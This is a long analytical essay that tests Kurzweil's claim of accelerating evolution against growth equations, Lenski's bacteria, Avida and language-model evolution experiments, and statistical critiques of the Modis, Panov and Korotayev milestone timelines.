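dX/dt = g·X^φ

X is now the number of genes or functions, g is still a constant, and φ is still the strength of the feedback. Dividing both sides by X gives the percentage growth rate, g·X^(φ−1). As X rises, this rate falls if φ is below 1, stays constant if φ is 1, and rises if φ is above 1.

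For any φ other than 1, the solution is

X^(1−φ) = X₀^(1−φ) + (1−φ)·g·t

where X₀ is the starting level. When φ is above 1, the right-hand side shrinks to zero at a finite date, and X becomes infinite there. A φ of 2 gives the formula C/(T − t) for hyperbolic growth.

Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1−φ) times as long as the one before. In the table, the first doubling always takes 100 million years.

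| φ | First four doubling times (million years) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100, 200, 400, 800 | Equal additions, no feedback |
| 0.5 | 100, 141, 200, 283 | Feedback, but slowing percentage growth |
| 1 | 100, 100, 100, 100 | Exponential growth |
| 1.5 | 100, 71, 50, 35 | Infinite after 341 million years |
| 2 | 100, 50, 25, 12.5 | Infinite after 200 million years |

Every row except the first includes feedback, but only the last two show acceleration in the strict sense.

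Gene duplication alone would put φ near 1, provided each gene is as likely to produce a useful copy in a large genome as in a small one. If useful jobs for new genes become harder to find as the genome fills up, φ is lower. For φ to exceed 1, each gene has to become more productive as the genome grows. Proofreading could have that effect only if it kept improving. A single improvement raises g once and leaves φ unchanged, so growth becomes faster but does not keep accelerating. The same is true of sex or any other innovation that happens once.

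Sharov's straight line for functional DNA corresponds to a φ of 1. If life instead began on Earth, functional DNA must have grown rapidly early on, and φ is about 0.7. In that case, feedback operated throughout, but percentage growth slowed from the beginning.

### Lenski's bacteria

Richard Lenski, an evolutionary biologist at Michigan State University, began an experiment in 1988 with twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Every day, researchers move a hundredth of each culture into fresh liquid containing a small, fixed amount of glucose. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold before the next transfer, which takes about 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations, the team freezes samples, which stay alive, so that later bacteria can compete against their ancestors. Fitness is the ratio of the later bacteria's growth rate to their ancestors' when the two compete.

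Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski (2013), in *Long-Term Dynamics of Adaptation in Asexual Populations*, fitted two curves to the first 50,000 generations. Both curves flatten over time, but only one has a ceiling. The curve without a ceiling, a power law, fitted much better:

w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.095

Here w is average fitness relative to the ancestor and t is the number of generations. A power law fitted to only the first 20,000 generations also predicted the later gains accurately, but the curve with a ceiling predicted too little improvement.

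By this formula, fitness rises by 19 percent in the first 1,000 generations and by less than 2 percent between generations 50,000 and 60,000. It reaches twice the ancestral level after about 286,000 generations, or 120 years at the laboratory's pace. The next doubling would take roughly 175,000 years. This slowdown corresponds to a φ of about −9.5 in the growth equation, so gains in fitness make further gains much smaller. The figure applies only to fitness, and a bacterium could acquire a complicated new ability but grow only slightly faster.

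Wiser and colleagues derived the power law from two features of the populations. Because the bacteria are asexual, lineages with different useful mutations compete, and many of those mutations disappear. A useful mutation also tends to help less in a bacterium that is already fit. Models without such diminishing returns can produce a similar curve, so the flattening does not prove this explanation.

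*Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) tested the forecast over another 10,000 generations with more than 1,100 new contests. Fitness in nine of the populations rose by 5.1 percent between generations 40,000 and 60,000. The power law had predicted 3.9 percent, and the curve with a ceiling had predicted 1.3 percent. The gain was 2.4 percent in the first half of that period and 2.7 percent in the second. This apparent speeding up was well within the variation among populations, but the slowdown had become too small to detect.

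In some populations, mutations raised the mutation rate many times over, which made fitness improve faster. Akst reports in *Evolvability, observed* that the most successful strains in the experiment were those with the greatest potential to adapt further. Even so, average fitness rose ever more slowly over the first 50,000 generations.

Lenski and colleagues had to leave the population with the most dramatic innovation out of the follow-up because the standard contests no longer work for it. That population evolved the ability to eat citrate, a chemical in the liquid that neither the ancestor nor any other population can use as food. The nine remaining populations show how bacteria improve at one way of life, so they are poor evidence about what happens when bacteria gain another.

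According to *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* (Fink and Manhart, 2026), the slowdown in Lenski's data does not depend on whether researchers measure a fitness advantage per generation or per daily growth cycle. Both measures give the same long-term trend, although they rank the populations differently at almost every date. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, however, fitness levels off by one measure while it keeps rising by the other. The slowdown also appears beyond *E. coli*. *Parallel but distinct adaptive routes in the budding and fission yeasts*, which follows two yeasts through 10,000 generations, describes declining adaptability as a reproducible result of long-term experiments.

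*Return of the coli* (Barrick, 2025) reports that the *E. coli* experiment is still running and reached 82,500 generations in November 2025. When the 80,000-generation samples were frozen in August 2024, Barrick was fairly sure they were the fittest yet but left the measurements to later experiments.

### Digital organisms

Evolution runs much faster in Avida, a virtual world of computer programs that copy themselves. Each program has a genome made of instructions, and copying errors produce mutations. Offspring overwrite other programs, so programs that copy themselves quickly tend to spread. Programs that perform certain logical tasks receive extra processing time, which lets them copy themselves sooner.

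Adami, Ofria and Collier (2000), in *Evolution of biological complexity*, used such programs to study genomic complexity, which they define as the information a genome stores about its environment. Their measure compares the programs in a settled population one position at a time. If every successful program has the same instruction at a position, that position counts in full. If any instruction works there, the position counts for nothing. In symbols,

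C = L − (H₁ + H₂ + … + H_L)

where L is the length of the genome and each H is the variability at one position, from 0 to 1. A program of 100 instructions with 40 fixed positions and 60 completely free ones has a complexity of 40.

In a fixed environment, natural selection forces this quantity to increase. Mutations alter instructions at random, and selection keeps the changes that fit the environment better and removes most of the others, so information accumulates. Most of the information behind a complex task comes from reusing and extending instructions for simpler tasks. This is good evidence that selection pushes information upward and that complex abilities build on simpler ones, under conditions where researchers can record every mutation.

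But *Cascade of Complexity in Evolving Predator-Prey Dynamics* (2007) explains that complexity within a single niche rises only for a while, then levels off at the maximum amount of information the niche offers. In WebWorld, a computer model of food webs, the complexity of species levels off in a similar way. *Physical Complexity of Symbolic Sequences* points out that changing the environment generally reduces complexity by this measure, because what a genome stored about the old environment may be useless in the new one.

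Fitness in Avida follows the same kind of power law as fitness in Lenski's bacteria. Wiser (2015) found this in both the simplest and the most complex Avida environments studied, and suggested that it may be a general feature of evolving systems. Avida has no cells or chemistry, so the biology of *E. coli* cannot explain both cases.

More demanding environments can lead evolution to produce greater complexity. In *Environmental Influence on the Evolution of Morphological Complexity in Machines*, Auerbach and Bongard (2014) evolved the bodies of simulated creatures that had to travel across flat ground or over slippery blocks. They tried 49 combinations of block height and spacing, and measured complexity by how varied the curves of each body's surface were. Selection for movement made bodies more complex than chance alone would have. When they also selected for simplicity, so that only useful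 complexity would remain, the blocks tended to produce more complex bodies than flat ground did. For complexity to keep rising in this way, the environment would have to keep becoming more demanding.

*A Simple Model of Unbounded Evolutionary Versatility as a Largest-Scale Trend* (2002) presents a theoretical model in which evolution accelerates. Populations adapt to an environment that changes at random. Their versatility, roughly the number of ways in which they can vary, can grow without limit only if the environment is highly dynamic, and evolution then speeds up. The model shows that self-accelerating evolution is possible, but the environmental changes that sustain it do not come from the organisms.

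### Evolving the ability to evolve

The best experimental evidence that evolution can speed itself up comes from work with two forms of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. One form makes cellulose and builds a mat on the surface of the liquid it grows in, while the other makes no cellulose and colonises the mat. In *Experimental evolution of evolvability* (2025), Barnett, Meister and Rainey required lineages to mutate back and forth between the two forms repeatedly. Lineages that failed to switch in time died out, and copies of successful ones replaced them.

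The experiment had four groups of eight lineages. In one group, which went through 80 switches, a gene that controls cellulose evolved a repeated sequence of seven DNA letters. Copying errors easily added or removed a repeat, which turned the gene off or on. The gene's mutation rate rose about 10,000-fold, while the rate elsewhere in the genome stayed the same. The extinction rate fell from 26 to 10 percent per switch once lineages used this mechanism. Two of the other groups evolved mutation rates 300 to 350 times higher across the whole genome.

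This experiment shows that a product of evolution can make later evolution much faster. The lineages with the unstable gene were also more likely to gain other useful mutations. But the main gain was in switching between two forms that the lineages had already produced dozens of times, and the experimenters had set up the contest that rewarded this switching. Biologists generally assume that the conditions for such selection among lineages are rare in nature.

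Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, found two routes to faster adaptation in Avida. Some populations alternated between two environments, each of which rewarded some tasks that the other penalised. After about 30,000 generations, the researchers took the most common program from each population and examined more than three million of its mutants. If the environment had switched about every 30 generations, the typical program had almost 46,000 mutants perfectly suited to the alternative environment. If the environment had never changed, the typical program had one such mutant or none.

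These programs could adapt quickly to conditions their ancestors had met, but this ability did not carry over to new conditions. Populations that had evolved higher mutation rates adapted faster to entirely new environments. A higher mutation rate raises g in the growth equation only up to a limit, so it cannot accelerate evolution indefinitely. Most mutations are neutral or harmful, and at some point the damage outweighs the benefit. None of these experiments shows that the feedback grows stronger as organisms become more complex.

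### Open-ended evolution and language models

Researchers in artificial life, a field that builds lifelike systems in software and other media, have long tried to get past such limits. They aim for open-ended evolution, which *TerraLingua* (2026) describes as the continuing production of new and increasingly complex outcomes without settling into equilibrium. Most earlier systems eventually stopped producing anything new. Success is also hard to measure, because researchers usually have to decide in advance what to count, and an open-ended system would produce things nobody had thought to count.

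Large language models have become a new source of variation for evolving computer programs. Random changes usually break a program, but a model trained on code can propose changes that are likely to run. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used this method in Core War, a game in which programs called warriors share a computer's memory and try to make one another crash. In each round, a language model evolved a new warrior against all the previous ones, so each success made the next round harder.

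The warriors became more robust against opponents in general. But warriors from independent runs also came to behave alike, which suggests the runs were approaching the same good strategy. An arms race can therefore sustain improvement without producing ever more variety. Kumar and colleagues changed how the programs evolved but kept the rules of the game and the goal of surviving in it fixed.

*TerraLingua* removes the fixed goal. Agents run by language models shape their own activities in a shared world instead of following a prompt to explore. This setting is more open than a single Avida niche, but it provides weaker evidence about biological evolution because the agents start with knowledge that people accumulated over thousands of years. Anything new they produce may owe more to that knowledge than to evolution inside the simulation.

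Other recent systems let a language model change the search procedure. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces the idea to the Gödel machine of 2003, a proposed program that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change was an improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proof with a practical test. Two other systems, Hyperagents and the Gödel Agent, can also edit the procedure that decides how they modify themselves, and have improved their performance in more than one domain. They come closer to Kurzweil's feedback than earlier artificial life did, because one improvement can directly help produce the next. For φ to exceed 1 in such a system, each proportional gain must take less time than the last, and better scores across several domains do not show whether this happens.

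### Experiments that could show a jump

Someone who thinks evolution accelerates can reply that these experiments are all too short or too closed to show it. Eukaryotic cells took more than a billion years to appear, while Lenski's bacteria have spent less than four decades in flasks with one main food, no predators and no sex. In Avida, programmers decide which tasks earn a reward. Perhaps neither system meets the conditions that Miconi sets for a sustained rise in maximum complexity. Without those conditions, Miconi argues, evolution may even prevent any rise. Evolution could therefore slow down in a flask and still accelerate where organisms keep creating new niches.

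This is a fair reply to anyone who treats the flask experiment as a model of life's whole history, but the evidence for acceleration is still missing. Experiments can also produce jumps, since one of Lenski's populations started eating citrate.

A more informative experiment would compare the speed of evolution before and after several jumps. Researchers could take an ancestor, a descendant with one major innovation and a later descendant with two, all from the same lineage. They would place many copies of each in the same set of unfamiliar environments and record how long each took to double its number of useful functions. If the doubling time shortened with every innovation, φ would be above 1 over that range. A constant doubling time would mean exponential growth, and a lengthening one would mean that feedback was too weak to sustain it.

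Digital organisms are the easiest to use, because researchers can count their functions, delete an innovation and rerun evolution without it. Their world could be made less closed by letting some programs use the waste of others as a resource, so that new organisms created new niches. A control world would remove the waste as fast as the programs produced it. If doubling times shortened only where waste accumulated, the new niches would be the likely cause.

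A smaller test with living cells could compare the frozen citrate-eating bacteria with their ancestors to see whether one innovation made later evolution faster. Testing for continuing acceleration would require a lineage with at least two such innovations, because after only one, it would look the same as a one-time increase in speed.

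## Timelines of major events and what their spacing shows

Laboratory evolution experiments cover a few decades at most, so writers who believe that change has sped up over billions of years usually argue from the dates of major events. Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) does this with several charts, the best known titled "Countdown to Singularity". Each dot marks a milestone, such as the first multicellular life or the printing press. Its horizontal position shows how long ago the milestone occurred, and its height shows how many years passed before the next one. On logarithmic scales, the dots lie close to a straight line, with gaps shrinking from billions of years to a few decades.

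Nobody disputes that the line is straight. The dispute is over whether it describes history or the way people write lists.

### Modis's milestones

The best-documented of these charts uses a list by Modis, who rejects Kurzweil's conclusions. Modis gathered timelines from thirteen sources, including Sagan's cosmic calendar and the American Museum of Natural History. He sorted their 302 events into time bins that were wider for earlier periods (Modis, 2012, *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*). He counted each cluster of events as one milestone, dated by their average. This gave him 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome. Kurzweil left out the Big Bang and plotted the other 27.

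The table shows nine of these events. Their dates come from Modis, as given in Korotayev's *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018). The last two columns are calculated from those dates, one using 2029, the singularity date that Korotayev fitted to the list, and the other using Modis's formula for complexity.

| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years to next milestone | Share of the time left until 2029 | Complexity added (Industrial Revolution = 1) |
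|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milky Way | 10 billion | 6 billion | 60% | 0.00000002 |
| First eukaryotes | 2 billion | 1 billion | 50% | 0.0000001 |
| First mammals, birds and dinosaurs | 210 million | 71 million | 34% | 0.000002 |
| Chimpanzees and humans diverge | 5.1 million | 2.9 million | 57% | 0.00004 |
| *Homo sapiens* | 555,000 | 230,000 | 41% | 0.0005 |
| Agriculture | 11,000 | 6,093 | 55% | 0.02 |
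| Printing press, New World, scientific method | 539 | 314 | 55% | 0.4 |
| Industrial Revolution | 225 | 125 | 49% | 1 |
| Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 50 | 45 | 57% | 2.8 |

Modis wanted to turn the dates into a measure of complexity. He defines the importance of a milestone as the complexity it adds multiplied by the number of years until the next milestone. He then assumes that all the milestones are equally important, on the grounds that each is of the very highest importance. That leaves

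complexity added = I / ΔT

where I is the same constant for every milestone and ΔT is the wait for the next one. The shorter the wait, the more complexity the milestone added.

This formula restates the gaps between dates and doesn't measure complexity. Under the formula, the milestone that groups nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor added about 22 million times as much complexity as the first eukaryotes, even though eukaryotes are the clearest jump that biologists have found by counting genes and cell types.

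The result also depends on how finely the compiler divides history. If a new entry splits a gap of 100 years into two gaps of 50, the complexity added over that century quadruples, from 1/100 to 2/50, even though only the list has changed. Later events can also change the complexity attributed to an earlier one. Modis had expected the next milestone after the internet to come in 2033. When he decided that AI had become that milestone in 2023, the gap shrank from 38 years to 28, and the complexity attributed to the internet in the 1990s rose by about a third.

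### Korotayev's curve

Kurzweil calls the acceleration in his charts exponential. Korotayev points out that it is hyperbolic, since a straight line on these axes means that the gap shrinks in proportion to the time remaining before some fixed date. To find that date, he borrows a step from the Russian physicist Alexander Panov and divides one by each gap, which gives a rate in milestones per year. The curve that best fits Modis's list is

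rate = 2.054 / (2029 − year)

The formula puts the rate of milestones at roughly one per billion years two billion years ago, one per thousand years two thousand years ago, and one per century around 1800. The rate becomes infinite in 2029. The formula accounts for 99.9% of the variation in the data (R squared = 0.999).

Panov had compiled his own list of 20 events, from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991. Korotayev fitted the curve 1.886/(2027 − year) to it, again with an R squared of 0.999.

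Korotayev writes that he had serious doubts about both lists, including many objections to their choice of events and dates. He changed his mind because the two fits agreed, even though Modis and Panov had worked without knowing of each other, shared no sources, and had not tried to fit this formula. Until the early 1970s, world population also followed a hyperbola with nearly the same end date. Korotayev concludes that a simple regularity has governed the growth of complexity on Earth for about four billion years.

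Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2024), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, propose a mechanism for it. New things arise when existing things combine, and the number of possible combinations explodes as things accumulate. If larger combinations succeed less often by a constant factor α for each extra ingredient, the rate of new milestones is approximately

dM/dt = ν·(1 + α)^M

where M is the number of milestones so far and ν sets the time scale. This produces the same kind of hyperbola, with α at 0.67 for Modis's list and 0.84 for Panov's.

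The model treats the milestones themselves as the ingredients that combine to produce later ones. This is hard to take literally, since Modis's list includes both flowering plants and the Buddha. The model shows that combination could generate such a curve, but any list with the same spacing would fit equally well, whatever had caused the events. The more useful result is that M becomes infinite only when Bellina and colleagues replace the model's separate time steps with a smooth curve. When they calculate it in steps, M grows explosively but stays finite at every date.

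### Even spacing on a logarithmic timeline

The main objection is that almost any list of this kind would produce the curve. A blog post, *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006), gives the derivation. A timeline from the Big Bang to the present has to compress the distant past to leave room for recent events, usually with a logarithmic scale. If events fill the page evenly, the number of years between them shrinks toward the present.

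Let x₁ be the distance of the first event from the present, x₂ the distance of the next one, and so on. Even spacing on a logarithmic scale means that

log xᵢ − log xᵢ₊₁ = a constant

so each distance is a fixed fraction r of the one before it, and xᵢ₊₁ = r·xᵢ. The gap between the two events is therefore

xᵢ − xᵢ₊₁ = (1 − r)·xᵢ

The gap is proportional to the distance from the present. The rate is one divided by the gap, or 1/((1 − r)·xᵢ), which is Korotayev's formula with 1/(1 − r) in place of 2.054. The singularity falls at the end of the timeline because the author counts back from that point.

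Even if equally important events had happened at a steady rate, an author could, for example, list only three, from 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago. The gaps of 900 and 90 years would then make the pace seem to increase tenfold.

There are good reasons to expect authors to choose more events from the recent past. According to the blog post, someone living in 1600 would have named as many world-shaking events for the previous century as people today name for the twentieth, but a modern author reduces the sixteenth century to the Reformation. The AI researcher Schmidhuber (2007) made his own list of historic events, in which each interval was about half the one before and the series converged around 2040. He suggested that the pattern might reflect how much space human memory and history books give to different parts of the past.

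Modis has raised the same doubt about his own data. He recalls a woman who told him he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the internet, and he wondered whether anyone would know what either was in a thousand years. In his 2025 update paper, he answers that the most important milestones would survive such forgetting. His fit also depends mostly on milestones since the Renaissance, which he thinks is too recent for anything so important to have been forgotten.

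This deals with only part of the problem, because authors who forget no events can still distort the spacing by lumping more of them together the further back they go. Modis's list combines the printing press, the European discovery of America and the beginnings of experimental science into one milestone, although about a century and a half separates Gutenberg from Galileo. The same list gives modern physics and nuclear energy separate milestones, 50 years apart.

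### What the number 2.054 means

Korotayev measures the time left until 2029 from the start of each gap between milestones. A constant of 2.054 therefore means that the next milestone would arrive after 1/2.054, or 49 percent, of that time has passed. The actual shares on Modis's list range from 34 to 75 percent.

The constant of 2 depends on where in each gap the measurement starts, so it has no deeper significance. Korotayev reports in a footnote that Alexey Fomin repeated the calculation for Panov's list, measuring from the middle of each gap instead of the start, and found a constant closer to 1.

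If events are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale of time remaining, the constant can be calculated from just the number of events and the time remaining at the first and last. Modis's 27 milestones run from 10 billion years before 2029 to 34 years before it, so the remaining time shrinks by a factor of about 300 million in 26 steps. On average, each step leaves 47 percent of the remaining time, so r is 0.47 and the constant, 1/(1 − r), is 1.9. Panov's list covers a factor of about 110 million in 19 steps, which gives an r of 0.38 and a constant of 1.6.

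The fitted values are slightly higher, at 2.054 and 1.886, partly because the real spacing is uneven and partly because Korotayev rounds an exponent in his formula down to 1. But each value depends mostly on how many events Modis or Panov chose to include. Over the same span, evenly spaced milestones would have given Modis a constant of 1.3 if he had listed 14 of them and 3.2 if he had listed 53. Korotayev was struck by how close his two constants were, but they are close because Modis chose about three events for every tenfold reduction in the remaining time and Panov chose about 2.4.

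### How much a fit of 0.999 proves

The two axes share data, so the R squared of 0.999 is less remarkable than it would be for two quantities measured separately. The time from a milestone to the end of the list is the sum of all the gaps that follow, including the gap plotted on the other axis. A gap can therefore never be longer than that time, and a very long gap can occur only far from the end.

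Even random dates would fit the line closely. We can estimate how closely by placing 27 dates at random on a logarithmic scale of the same span. In natural logarithms the list covers about 19.5 units, and numbers spread evenly over that range have a variance of 19.5²/12, or about 32. The random gaps scatter the points around the line with a variance of about 1.1. R squared is then roughly 32/(32 + 1.1), or 0.97.

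The milestones on the real list are spaced much more evenly than random dates would be, with about thirty times less scatter. But Modis's method would have evened out the spacing in any case, so the evenness is not strong evidence for the law. He merged neighbouring events into single milestones using bins that get wider further back in time, so two milestones could hardly end up close together on the scale. The averaging also shifted dates. The Cambrian explosion, which shares a milestone with the first trees and reptiles, appears at 430 million years ago, more than 70 million years too late. Panov's spacing is also even, probably because an author who divides history into eras avoids starting two of them at almost the same time.

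The fit also barely constrains the date of the singularity. If we fix the date at 2000 instead of 2029 and refit Modis's list, R squared falls only from 0.9989 to 0.9986. With the date at 2100, it is still 0.998. Moving the singularity by a few decades barely changes its distance from anything older than a thousand years, so the fitted date depends almost entirely on the last few milestones.

### The mirror image after the Big Bang

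Korotayev has since applied his method to the early universe. *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* (Korotayev, 2024) lists phases from the first 10⁻⁴³ seconds through the formation of atoms to the later generations of stars. The rate at which new phases began fits 0.549 divided by the number of years since the Big Bang, with an R squared of 0.999996. Change slows down in this list as steeply as it speeds up in the lists for Earth, and the abstract presents the two patterns as perfectly symmetrical.

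Later, the same paper concedes that the correlation "seems too good" and follows from the way it defines the rate. Each phase lasted so much longer than everything before it that its length nearly equaled the age of the universe when it ended. The photon epoch, for example, began 1,000 seconds after the Big Bang and ended at 18,000 years, so it lasted about 18,000 years. Korotayev uses the midpoint of each phase here, which is 9,000 years for the photon epoch, and multiplying that by a rate of one per 18,000 years gives one half. Nearly every phase gives the same answer regardless of the physics, so the fitted constant is close to 0.5.

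Korotayev therefore tries another test. He numbers the events in order and checks whether the logarithm of their dates rises steadily with the number. For ten events, the R squared is 0.97. This test is not much better, because any dates will rise once they are sorted. Ten dates chosen at random on a logarithmic scale and then sorted would typically give an R squared above 0.9.

I think the most damaging evidence against reading a law into the milestone lists is that authors find acceleration when they list recent events in more detail, and deceleration when they list early events in more detail. Modis gives the Big Bang and its "associated processes" a single milestone, while a later list by Korotayev, who fitted the curves, has ten transitions in the first 370,000 years alone. On a combined list, the rate of change would start out enormous, fall for billions of years and then rise again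 towards the present. Modis himself remarks that physicists asked for major events tend to concentrate on the early universe.

### Whether agreeing lists share one viewpoint

Most of the biological milestones also lie on or near the line of descent leading to humans. After the Cambrian, Modis's list includes mammals, primates, the first hominids, the first orangutans, the split from chimpanzees and *Homo sapiens*. Apart from flowering plants, it includes hardly anything that happened to other organisms in the last 200 million years. A list centered on beetles would use different branching points and leave out writing and the transistor. Modis (2022), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, admits that the list describes an "anthropic" universe but replies that, in a way, the human point of view is all that counts. That may be adequate for a history of humanity,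 but Kurzweil's law is supposed to cover evolution in general.

Kurzweil answers the charge that he chose points to fit his line by saying that he used fourteen lists, including those from Sagan and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, whose authors were mostly not thinking about acceleration. According to Kurzweil (2006), the lists give different dates for events such as the beginning of language and agriculture, but the points still form a straight line.

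Modis, who collected the data, is less confident about its independence. He writes that only twelve of the fifteen timelines were independent. One came without dates, so he added them, and another consisted of his own guesses. Some of the data came from a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. Only Sagan's calendar covered the whole period with dates. The 2025 update uses Sagan's calendar again, 25 events from the biochemist Paul Boyer, 25 from Modis and a colleague, 25 from ChatGPT, and a few suggestions from other scientists. ChatGPT learned from timelines that people had already written, so its events are hardly an independent source.

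Panov's list is better evidence of independence. Korotayev found that only one event, the origin of life, appears in both Panov's list and Modis's under much the same name and date. Between the Cambrian explosion and 150,000 years ago, the two lists correspond only loosely. Both include the extinction of the dinosaurs and the first stone tools, but only Modis includes flowering plants and the first orangutans, and only Panov includes the standardised stone tools of 400,000 years ago.

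Korotayev thinks the matching curves are more impressive because the lists contain different events. But we should also expect this match if the curve comes from the way people make lists. Two samples from a history that really was accelerating would contain different events and follow the same curve too, so agreement between the lists cannot show which explanation is right.

Two authors can share a viewpoint without sharing sources or copying each other. Modis and Panov both compiled their lists around 2000 and counted back from their own time. Both relied on the periods into which geologists and historians divide the past, and those periods tend to get shorter towards the present, partly because more evidence survives from recent times.

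Lists of major events from different centuries would help test whether the acceleration is real. A list written in 1900 should converge near 2029 if history has been accelerating towards that date, but near 1900 if the pattern comes from how events were selected. The little evidence available is mixed. Korotayev reports that Henry Adams, writing in 1909, calculated a date of 1921 by one method and 2025 by another. Panov presented his results in 2003 and calculated that the singularity would fall in 2004. The dates 1921 and 2004 are close to when they were calculated, as we would expect if selection explains the pattern, while 2025 is not. Comparing the major events in encyclopaedias printed over several centuries would be more informative than fitting another curve to lists from around 2000.

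### Extending the line to the present

In 2005 the blogger Kevin Drum noticed that one of Kurzweil's charts stopped about 30 years before it was published. In *The Singularity*, published in Washington Monthly, he extended the line to the month before he wrote and found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about once a week. Drum agreed with Kurzweil that intelligent machines were coming, but asked why they hadn't already arrived if the chart was right.

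Kurzweil replied by email that it is not valid to extend a line on a chart with two logarithmic axes. A logarithmic time axis that counts back from the present cannot reach the future. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, repeats the point to the writer Kevin Kelly and calls the extension "utterly invalid". He argues that forecasters may extend a trend only on an ordinary time axis, and only after checking that the technology will not run into a limit. The milestone charts show only that change has accelerated in the past.

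He is right about the future, but Drum extended the line over 30 years that had already happened, and the chart was supposed to describe the past. A pattern that held for billions of years and then failed in the three decades with the best records needs an explanation. Selection offers a simple one, since people listing the greatest events in history don't choose recent events that are only weeks apart.

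If the reply is correct and no one can extend the line, the milestone charts provide no date for the Singularity, and Kurzweil's forecast has to rest on other trends, mainly in computing. The objection about even spacing still applies to the charts as evidence of past acceleration.

### Forecasts of a slowdown

Modis and Korotayev both accept that the milestones accelerated, yet both expect a slowdown. Modis thinks that all natural growth eventually follows an S-curve. He therefore fits a bell-shaped curve to the complexity added by each milestone, so that the running total forms an S. His formula is

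complexity added = M·a / ((1 + e^(−a(n − n₀)))·(1 + e^(a(n − n₀))))

where n is the number of the milestone on the list, n₀ is the position of the peak, M is the eventual total and a sets how sharply the curve rises and falls. Using milestone numbers instead of years spreads out the crowded recent entries.

The bell curve fitted to the original list peaked in the 1990s. But Modis reports that an exponential fitted the 27 values about as well, except that it overestimated the most recent one. The evidence that complexity was about to decline therefore came largely from one 45-year interval.

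Korotayev compares the pace of major change to world population growth, which left its hyperbolic curve decades before the date at which the formula would have become infinite. He thinks the pace of major change has begun to leave its curve too, and he cites studies that found slower economic and scientific growth in recent decades. LePoire makes the same comparison in *Tickling the Dragon’s Tail of Complexity* and expects progress to continue at a calmer pace, constrained partly by energy and the environment.

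Growth cannot follow a hyperbola all the way to infinity, but it could settle into a constant doubling time instead of slowing down. If authors' choices produced the acceleration in the lists, the lists cannot be used to predict when it will end either. The case would then have to rest on the studies of growth rates alone.

Modis's 2025 update drops everything before the domestication of fire, which he puts 700,000 years before 2000. It groups 128 events into 14 milestones, with AI in 2023 as the latest. The peak now lies just before the AI milestone. Modis forecasts the next milestone of similar importance for 2052, or 2050 if the fit uses only the 56 entries for events that came up at least twice. The gaps then lengthen, with later milestones forecast for around 2085 to 2092 and 2142 to 2163.

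Modis's dates show no slowdown so far. About 45 years passed between the nuclear energy and internet milestones, and 28 between the internet and AI, which is the shortest gap on the list. The decline appears only in the part of the curve he extrapolated. He notes that every milestone before the Renaissance lies on a plain exponential and hardly affects the fit.

### Dates that have already passed

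Several of these forecasts are now old enough to check. The table compares the dates they imply for milestones after the internet, which Modis places in 1995. Korotayev does not use his formula as a forecast, but its dates here come from applying it one step at a time from 1995.

| Source of the dates | Milestones after the internet |
|---|---|
| Modis's exponential fit | 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020, 2021 |
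| Korotayev's formula for Modis's list | 2012, 2020, 2024, 2026 |
| Modis's bell-shaped fit | 2033, 2078 |
| Modis's later judgement of what happened | 2023 |

In 2012 Modis remarked that the exponential pattern implied more milestones in 2025 than in the twentieth century, which has three on his list. His exponential assumes that complexity grows by a constant factor with each milestone, so the gaps between milestones shrink by a constant factor and add up to a finite time. Based on his own table, the number of milestones becomes infinite around 2022, so the pattern gives no value for 2025. His later list has no milestone in 2025.

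His preferred forecast did not do well either. In the paper on entropy, he counted the lack of a new milestone since the internet as support for the bell-shaped curve, and suggested that a cluster of advances including AI might form the next one in 2033. He then dated AI to 2023, ten years earlier than the bell-shaped curve predicted and 14 years later than the exponential curve did. He considers the new results largely compatible with the old ones, but a forecast that missed by ten years on a predicted wait of 38 is weak support for a curve that extends to 2515.

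The checks also depend on the forecasters' judgement about what counts as a milestone. No rule was fixed in advance for whether AI is one milestone or several, and an author who divided it as finely as Modis divided twentieth-century physics could bring the list closer to Korotayev's dates. The literal extrapolation fails more clearly, because nobody could reasonably count an event comparable to agriculture or the printing press in every week since 2005.

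## The growth of tools, knowledge and population

A list of milestones depends on what its author chooses to count. Archaeologists can instead count the steps it took to make a stone tool, and historians can estimate how many people were alive and how much they produced. These records cover only the human part of Kurzweil's argument, but that part includes the best candidate for the feedback he describes, in which inventions help feed more people, who then invent more things.

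### Why culture can outpace genes

Cumulative culture is knowledge and technique that people build up over generations, beyond what any one of them could invent alone. Many animals learn habits from one another, as *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* points out. But culture is cumulative only if later generations build on what earlier ones worked out, a process researchers call the ratchet effect.

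A technique can spread faster than a mutation because it can pass between any two people who meet, including from a child to a grandparent, whereas a mutation spreads only when its carriers have offspring. A good technique can cross a continent within a lifetime. Strimling, Enquist and Eriksson (2009) note in *Repeated learning makes cultural evolution unique* that people get their genes only once but can replace one practice with another at any age, so how common a practice becomes depends on how likely people are to keep it as well as how easily it spreads.

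People can also combine ideas more freely than animals can combine genes. An animal can mix its genes only with those of its own or a closely related species, while Gutenberg combined a screw press like those winemakers used with a goldsmith's metalworking skills. People also search deliberately. Mutations occur whether or not they would help, but a toolmaker can look for a change that solves a particular problem and reject a bad idea without building it.

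Deliberate search does not require much understanding. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* reviews experiments in which chains of volunteers made paper aeroplanes, hand-axes or baskets, or solved difficult problems, with each volunteer learning from earlier ones. Results could improve even when people misunderstood why a change helped, as long as they copied the successful versions. Improvement was more likely when people could teach or talk to one another, and when groups were larger or partly connected.

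Genetic and cultural evolution both involve variation, inheritance and selection, which gives Kurzweil some support for treating them as one process. But ideas arise and spread so differently from genes that we can't predict the speed of one process from the speed of the other.

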